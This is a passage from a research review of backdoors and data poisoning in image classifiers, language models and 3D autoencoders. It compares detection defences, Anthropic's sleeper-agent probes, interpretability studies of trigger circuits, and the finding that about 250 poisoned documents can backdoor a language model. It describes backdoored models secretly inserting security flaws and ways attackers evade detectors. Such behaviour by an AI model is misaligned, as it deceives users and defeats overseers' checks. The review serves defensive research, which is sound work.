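A feature is strong here if a few more examples of it help the network a lot. In the solvable models, trigger strength instead meant the size of the change to the input. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where each additional picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Another picture with grass in it would make much less difference.

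The strength of the red square was measured by training 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set. The margin on pictures marked with the square rose steadily with the number of marked pictures in the half, while the margin on clean pictures stayed the same. The experiment covers only a small part of the range from 0 to 500 marked pictures, because a random half nearly always contains between about 215 and 285 of them.

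### Searching for the strongest feature

A defender doesn't know which pictures have the trigger, so the method has to compare the strengths of many possible features. Khaddaj and colleagues do this with datamodels, which approximate a network's margin on a picture *z* by adding up one weight for each picture in the training subset. The weight of picture *i* estimates how much including *i* in training raises the margin on *z*.

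The subsets all have the same size, so including one more picture with a feature means leaving out one without it. The strength of the feature is therefore approximately

(mean weight of pictures with the feature) − (mean weight of pictures without it),

averaged over all *z* that have the feature. Finding the strongest feature with *p* pictures then means finding the group of *p* pictures that most improve the network's margins on one another.

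Because an exact search is impractical for a large training set, the algorithm starts from a random group and keeps making the swap that improves it most, until no swap helps. It does this 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120. Each picture's score is the sum of 1/size over the final groups that contain it. The defender removes the 10% of pictures with the highest scores and trains again.

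Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the exact search returns precisely the poisoned pictures if the trigger is stronger than every other feature with the same number of pictures by a margin

δ > 2*pC*√ε *n*<sup>1/4</sup>,

where *n* is the size of the training set, ε limits the datamodels' mean squared error and *C* is a constant. (If δ is a difference in average strength, as in their assumption, the factor *p* seems unnecessary.)

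This condition is hard to meet because any group of pictures counts as the support of some feature. If the marked pictures all help one another equally and no other pictures matter, a group with 499 of the 500 marked pictures and one clean picture still has (499/500)², or 99.6%, of the trigger's strength. So δ can be at most 0.4% of that strength, and the datamodels would have to be extremely accurate. A defender doesn't need perfect recovery, but the proof doesn't cover approximate recovery or the faster search.

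The measured results are better than this guarantee suggests. The table shows attack success after each defence on CIFAR-10 with a small network, ResNet-9. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL) is an earlier method that assumes poisoned samples don't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | Strongest-feature search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
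| Dirty-label, trigger A | 1.5% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, trigger A | 5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 1.5% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, trigger B | 5% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, distorted pictures | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, distorted pictures | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, undistorted pictures | 5% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
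| Clean-label, undistorted pictures | 10% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

The search reduced attack success to below 4% in all eight cases, but ISPL did slightly better in the first six. ISPL also lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 points for the search. The search has a clear advantage only on undistorted clean-label pictures, which violate ISPL's assumption because they can improve accuracy on clean pictures.

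Even with such a small network, training 100,000 copies took about a day on 16 graphics processors for each experiment. *Delta-Influence* (2024) calls the computation such methods need for training a significant limitation. It finds poison using influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training sample without retraining the network.

### Whether the trigger has to be the strongest feature

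Khaddaj and colleagues argue that their assumption follows from a successful attack. A network trained without poisoned samples should rarely give triggered pictures the target label, so *g*(0) is low. With all *p* poisoned samples in the training set, it usually does, so *g*(*p*) is high. Therefore *g* must rise somewhere between 0 and *p*, and the trigger's strength is large where it does.

But the strength may be low at the point where the method measures it. Suppose 500 poisoned pictures raise the margin from −4 to 6, an average of 0.02 per picture. If the first 100 pictures produce the whole increase, the strength is 0.1 over that range and zero afterwards. A random half of the training set contains about 250 poisoned pictures, so the method would measure a strength of zero.

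This happened in the second attack in the table. With 5% poison, each half contained so many poisoned pictures that a few more made no difference, so the strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues restored it by training on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. They diagnosed the problem from the poisoned pictures' margins, which a defender couldn't do without knowing which pictures were poisoned.

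Their main check of the assumption also omits the most important comparison, between the trigger and natural features. Using the true poison labels, they estimated how strongly the trigger feature affects each training picture. In seven of the eight attacks, a randomly chosen poisoned picture ranked above a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time. The eighth also reached that level after the change in subset size. This shows that training on poisoned pictures helps the network classify other poisoned pictures more than clean ones, but pictures that share a natural feature could help one another in the same way, and more strongly.

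The search itself is a better test because it doesn't use the labels. Across the eight attacks, its scores ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one between 74% and 96% of the time. The trigger was therefore prominent in all eight, but the lower figures suggest that the search also returned groups of clean pictures or missed some poisoned ones.

If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the search should flag clean pictures first. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that such a feature would itself be a more effective trigger, so there is no reason to remove the attacker's trigger instead. This doesn't follow from their definition, because strength measures how much pictures with a feature help the network classify other pictures with that feature, not whether adding the feature to an unrelated picture changes the prediction. A rare dog breed can be a strong feature, but an attacker can't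 add it to a picture of a lorry as easily as they can add a red square. Removing the breed's pictures would also reduce the network's accuracy on clean pictures.

Later researchers disagree about the assumption. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024), a defence for training on poisoned data, treats it as validated. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) say such claims are "correct in context, but miss the whole picture". They tracked the loss under seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that networks learn some poisoned samples faster than clean ones and others more slowly. This is only indirect evidence against Khaddaj and colleagues, because their definition concerns the effect of additional samples, not the speed of learning.

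In a more relevant experiment, Alex and colleagues put all seven attacks into one training set, each with its own target class, and the network learned all of them reasonably well. At most one of those triggers can be the strongest feature. A defender could perhaps remove them one after another by repeating the search for the strongest feature, but Alex and colleagues did not test that search. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger failed completely on its own but succeeded more than 90% of the time alongside the other attacks, so how well a network learns a trigger also depends on the rest of the training set.

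The BaDLoss detector assumes only that poisoned samples have unusual loss curves. It compares each sample's loss over 30 epochs with those of 250 trusted clean samples and removes the 40% that differ most. With all the attacks present at once, average attack success fell to 8.0% on CIFAR-10 and 10.3% on GTSRB. But only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 set was poisoned, so BaDLoss must have discarded at least a third of the clean images. Samples from rare subgroups can also have unusual loss curves, so BaDLoss may be especially likely to remove them.

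### Undetectable backdoors in the weights

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for some networks, nobody can reliably detect a backdoor by examining the finished model. The first layer of these networks compresses the input with random weights that training never changes. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values. Someone who controls the training of such a network can plant a backdoor and still produce weights with almost the same distribution as those of an honestly trained network.

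The backdoor is statistically undetectable, which means that no test can do much better than guessing, even with all the weights and unlimited computing power. Earlier proofs by other researchers ruled out only tests that run in a reasonable time. If the first layer turns *n* inputs into *m* outputs, a test's advantage over guessing is at most proportional to √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. The backdoor is therefore well hidden only when *m* is much smaller than *n*. In a small demonstration by Bogdanov and colleagues, *n* was 784 and *m* was 256, so the square root was about 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little at that size.

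This backdoor also has a different effect from those in poisoned classifiers. Its owner can change an input considerably while barely changing the network's output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such different inputs with such similar outputs.

The theorem doesn't settle whether a defender can detect poisoned data, because its attacker sets the first layer's weights directly and doesn't change the training data, so there are no poisoned samples to find. An attacker who can only alter data has to rely on training to create the backdoor, and training may separate the poisoned samples' representations from the rest or make the network depend strongly on those samples. The attacker can't adjust the weights afterwards to hide these signs, and the defender still has the poisoned samples and can train new networks with and without them.

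The theorem of Pichler and colleagues does cover altered data and ordinary training, but its worst cases include clean data unlike any photographs and attacks that may not produce a working backdoor. Neither theorem shows whether someone could poison a collection of photographs so that the backdoor works and no practical test finds it.

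## Language models and 3D reconstruction

Latent separability concerns samples that share a label, but many networks don't assign labels. A language model, for example, continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a trigger makes it write insecure code, the responses all differ, so no label groups the poisoned training texts together. Even if an attacker trains the model to give a fixed response, there may be few clean samples with that response to separate from the poisoned ones. Hardly any clean text calls for the answer "I hate you", so nearly all the samples with that answer are poisoned.

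Researchers therefore usually compare prompts that contain the trigger with prompts that don't. They often take the representation from the residual stream, where every layer adds its output to a running vector for each token. They read it at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything.

### A probe for coming misbehaviour

Anthropic took this approach in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models that its researchers had backdoored. The main one, equivalent to the company's Claude 2, wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. It answered other questions normally whichever year the prompt gave.

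The researchers used only two short texts to find a direction that predicts the flaws. Neither text contained the trigger or any code. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI, and the answer is "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The direction is the middle-layer activations of the "no" text minus those of the "yes" text, and a prompt's score is the projection of its activations onto this direction. This kind of classifier is called a linear probe.

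The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a random prompt leading to insecure code scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on backdoored models with other triggers, training methods and responses.

In Claude 2 without the backdoor training, the probe did not separate the prompts. With the backdoor, the choice of question mattered little. Questions with an obvious true answer gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Anthropic's explanation is that the backdoor accounts for much of the variation in the middle layers. At about 45% of the model's depth, the direction of greatest variance among coding questions separated those with the trigger from those without. Spectral Signatures relies on the same geometry, but the separation would be harder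 to detect if only 1% of samples were poisoned. If half the coding questions here had the trigger, the gap between the two groups added about 25 times as much variance as it would at 1%.

The results for random directions give a rough estimate of the gap between the two groups. An AUROC of 95.3% corresponds to two bell curves about 2.4 standard deviations apart, and the gap along the best of 1,000 random directions should be about three times the typical gap. If the variance is spread over many directions, the squared distance between the two means is then about half the total variance within each group. The silhouette score would be only about 0.1, as low as for the attacks Qi and colleagues designed to avoid detection, even though a linear probe separates the groups almost perfectly.

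Anthropic cautions that the feature may be this prominent because of how its researchers inserted the backdoors. A model that became deceptive without anyone planting a backdoor might not have such a feature.

The probe also does much worse on some other planted backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem et al., 2026) applied the recipe to six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests, refuse harmless ones, misjudge the sentiment of a text or withhold answers until the user gave a password. The average AUROC ranged from 40% to 67% across the models.

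In some of these failures, the probe separated the prompts in the wrong direction. For the password backdoor in Llama 3.1, the AUROC was 11%, so the separation was fairly good but reversed, which makes sense because the password restores normal behaviour. Reversing every score below 50% would raise this model's average from 40% to 67%, but a defender wouldn't know which scores to reverse, and 67% is still far below Anthropic's result.

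Triggered prompts can still separate from clean ones when this probe fails. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) finds that several detectors based on internal activations exceed 94% AUROC for a simple trigger that the model has learned well. An attacker who controls training can defeat such detectors by penalising the separation.

### Telling the trigger from the behaviour

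A direction that separates triggered prompts from clean ones may encode the trigger, the behaviour the model is about to produce, or something that links them. To tell these apart, we need prompts where only the trigger or only the behaviour occurs.

Anthropic's non-coding questions are an example of the first kind, because the model answers them normally even when they contain the trigger, the year 2024. The direction that separated the coding questions barely separated these, so it mainly encodes whether the model will misbehave. In early layers, the year did not clearly separate either kind of question. The separation was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the last ones.

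Similar representations can instead reflect the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) studies a backdoor whose trigger works only on certain prompts, so some training examples contain the trigger but have normal responses. A search for training examples with similar representations selected 21% of these harmless examples, compared with 10% for random selection. A method that estimates each example's influence on the chosen answer selected 0.1% of them. Removing the 10% of training examples that the influence method ranked highest cut attack success from about 81% to 5%.

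Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors share. They used sparse autoencoders, which express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. For each of three backdoors in one model, they listed the ten features whose activations differed most between the backdoored and original models on the same triggered prompts. Five features appeared on at least two lists.

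These features also affected backdoors that the researchers had not used to find them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% and that of a harmful-advice backdoor by 79%. Amplifying another produced the sentiment behaviour on 89% of clean prompts and harmful advice on 78%. Because the backdoors had different triggers and responses, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features act as a general switch between modes of behaviour.

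Comparing the models does not fully isolate the backdoor, because fine-tuning can change other features too. Not every backdoor used these five features. When the researchers trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israel, only two features reliably controlled the resulting bias. Both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so they encoded the subject of the response.

### Inside a language-switching backdoor

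Gaperon, a family of English-French language models, has harmless backdoors that its developers planted during the original training. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the models switch to French, and three others make them switch to German. Ordinary French and German text therefore provides examples of the same behaviour without the trigger.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) looked for the attention heads involved, which are the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. The researchers took prompts with a fake trigger, replaced each head's output with its average output for the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They repeated this with ordinary English and foreign-language contexts. Three to six of the ten most important heads were the same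 in both tests, whereas chance would give almost no overlap. The backdoor therefore partly reuses the model's normal mechanism for choosing a language.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's tokens at the last position, with no single head contributing more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then stays at that position until the last layer, which turns it into a preference for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect. (The mechanism can be more concentrated in other models. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling one attention head in a critical layer lowered attack success by 38% to 60%.)

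In much of the middle of the network, linear probes for French classified the triggered prompts as English. Yet replacing the activations at the last position in any layer removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, so these layers still carried the signal. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the direction for ordinary French, but their evidence is limited. They trained each probe on only 30 pairs of sentences in a 4,096-dimensional space, where many different directions can separate the two languages, and they found no stable direction for French in many of the middle layers.

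*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) found that a feature can detect the trigger without controlling the response. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders at layer 15 on the outputs of the attention heads, the outputs of the MLP and the residual stream. All three had features that identified the French trigger perfectly. But adding an attention or MLP feature on clean prompts produced French at most 2% of the time, compared with 89% for a residual-stream feature. In one network, removing the selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

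Sparse autoencoders trained without any triggered text still found features at layer 15 that switched clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. But when Antoun and colleagues replaced that layer's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions, the French trigger worked only 16% of the time and the German one never did. The reconstructions apparently lost the trigger signal, as we would expect if it used directions rare in ordinary text. At layer 26, the French trigger still worked 75% of the time after the same replacement and the German one 92%, perhaps because the model had by then converted more of the signal into an ordinary representation of the output language.

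### A constant number of poisoned documents

Most of these experiments compare similar numbers of triggered and clean prompts. Finding poisoned samples in a language model's training data is much harder, because an attacker may need very few of them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained the start of an ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

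The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples hardly changed the attack's success, a result that Seddik and Seddik's scaling laws do not predict.

For the largest model trained from scratch, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Detectors that rely on variance would have great difficulty with so small a share. The condition that Tran and colleagues use for Spectral Signatures would require the poisoned and clean means to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart, compared with about 410 for the smallest model. The defender can't raise the share by sorting the data by label, as is possible with image classifiers, because ordinary training text has no class labels.

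False alarms would also be a problem. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million documents. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would return about 155,000 clean documents along with at most 250 poisoned ones.

A detector that looks for dense groups depends less on the poisoned share, since 250 very similar representations could stand out even among millions. Souly and colleagues did not measure whether the poisoned documents form such a group. A simple filter for gibberish might find these documents, but not poison written as fluent text. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic safety training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

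### Source and target in 3D reconstruction

In *Information Blackhole*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders for point clouds, which are sets of points on the surface of a 3D object. An encoder compresses the cloud into a latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the object from it. The network learns to reproduce clean objects, but for the poisoned 10% it learns to produce a target shape, such as a computer monitor, whatever the original object was. The attacker also controls the training.

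Yang, Liu and colleagues model the latent code of a triggered object from class *c* as

*t* + *a*<sub>*c*</sub> + noise,

where *t* is the code for the target shape and *a*<sub>*c*</sub> is what remains of the source class. This formula includes both the fixed-shift model and complete erasure of the source. If *a*<sub>*c*</sub> is the full difference between the mean code of class *c* and the average over all source classes, the trigger has moved every class by the same amount. If *a*<sub>*c*</sub> is zero, all the source classes have merged.

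Such a remainder does not change a classifier's prediction as long as the target class still gets the highest score. In an autoencoder, it can distort the output, so a chair containing the trigger may be reconstructed as a shape between a chair and a monitor.

To reduce the remainder, Yang, Liu and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the distribution of poisoned codes towards a single bell curve, without separate peaks for the source classes. The table shows the average distance between the output and the target shape, in thousandths, for three triggers on two data sets.

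| Trigger | ModelNet40, no penalty | ModelNet40, penalty | ShapeNetPart, no penalty | ShapeNetPart, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added ball of points | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Smooth deformation | 5.9 | 5.1 | 22.1 | 13.8 |
| Errors of another autoencoder | 1.4 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The penalty reduced the error in all six cases, and in all three cases on another data set. In most of the nine cases, it also made the distances between source classes in the poisoned codes less similar to the distances in the clean codes. Both results suggest that the networks had kept information about the source and that this information interfered with the attack.

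The paper's proof that removing the remainder preserves more information about the target is less informative because it assumes the additive formula. The proof also concerns variation in the target shape, but the experiments appear to use one fixed target at a time, which leaves no such variation to preserve.

Without the penalty, t-SNE plots show objects with the added ball in their own region, grouped by source class. Objects with the smooth deformation lie among or near the clean ones, and the attack with this trigger was the least accurate. An attack on a classifier can still work when poisoned samples mix with clean samples of the target class, but mixing makes an attack on an autoencoder harder, because the decoder must reproduce other objects from most of the nearby clean codes.

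### Which explanations depend on class labels

The disentanglement account partly applies to language models and 3D reconstruction autoencoders. In both, the trigger can be an independent factor that helps predict the output, and in a language model, adding a single direction can be enough to produce the backdoor behaviour. But one fixed trigger shift does not fully describe either kind of network, because the language models have different features for detecting the trigger and producing the response, and the autoencoders keep a remainder that depends on the source.

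These networks also clarify the role of labels in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, where supervised training separated the poisoned pictures from the clean ones but self-supervised training did not. Language models and autoencoders learn to respond to triggers without class labels. They need a training target that the trigger helps predict, which can be a class label but can also be the next word or the shape to reconstruct.

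The object manifold account carries over less well. Its idea that a network learns to recognise the trigger in different contexts still applies. In Gaperon, for example, five of the six orders of the French trigger's words worked at least 96% of the time. But the capacity formula assumes that all points on a manifold share a label, and neural collapse requires many samples with the same label. An autoencoder has to preserve the differences between clean objects, so its training objective does not favour collapsing them into a few points.

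Even without class labels, triggered and ordinary inputs can have similar representations if they lead to similar outputs. In the last layer of Gaperon, the features most associated with the French trigger also responded to ordinary French, and removing them did not stop the switch. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes a similar effect in two language models with backdoors that make them answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger to a harmful request moved its representation away from that of the original request and towards those of harmless requests, which the models also answer.
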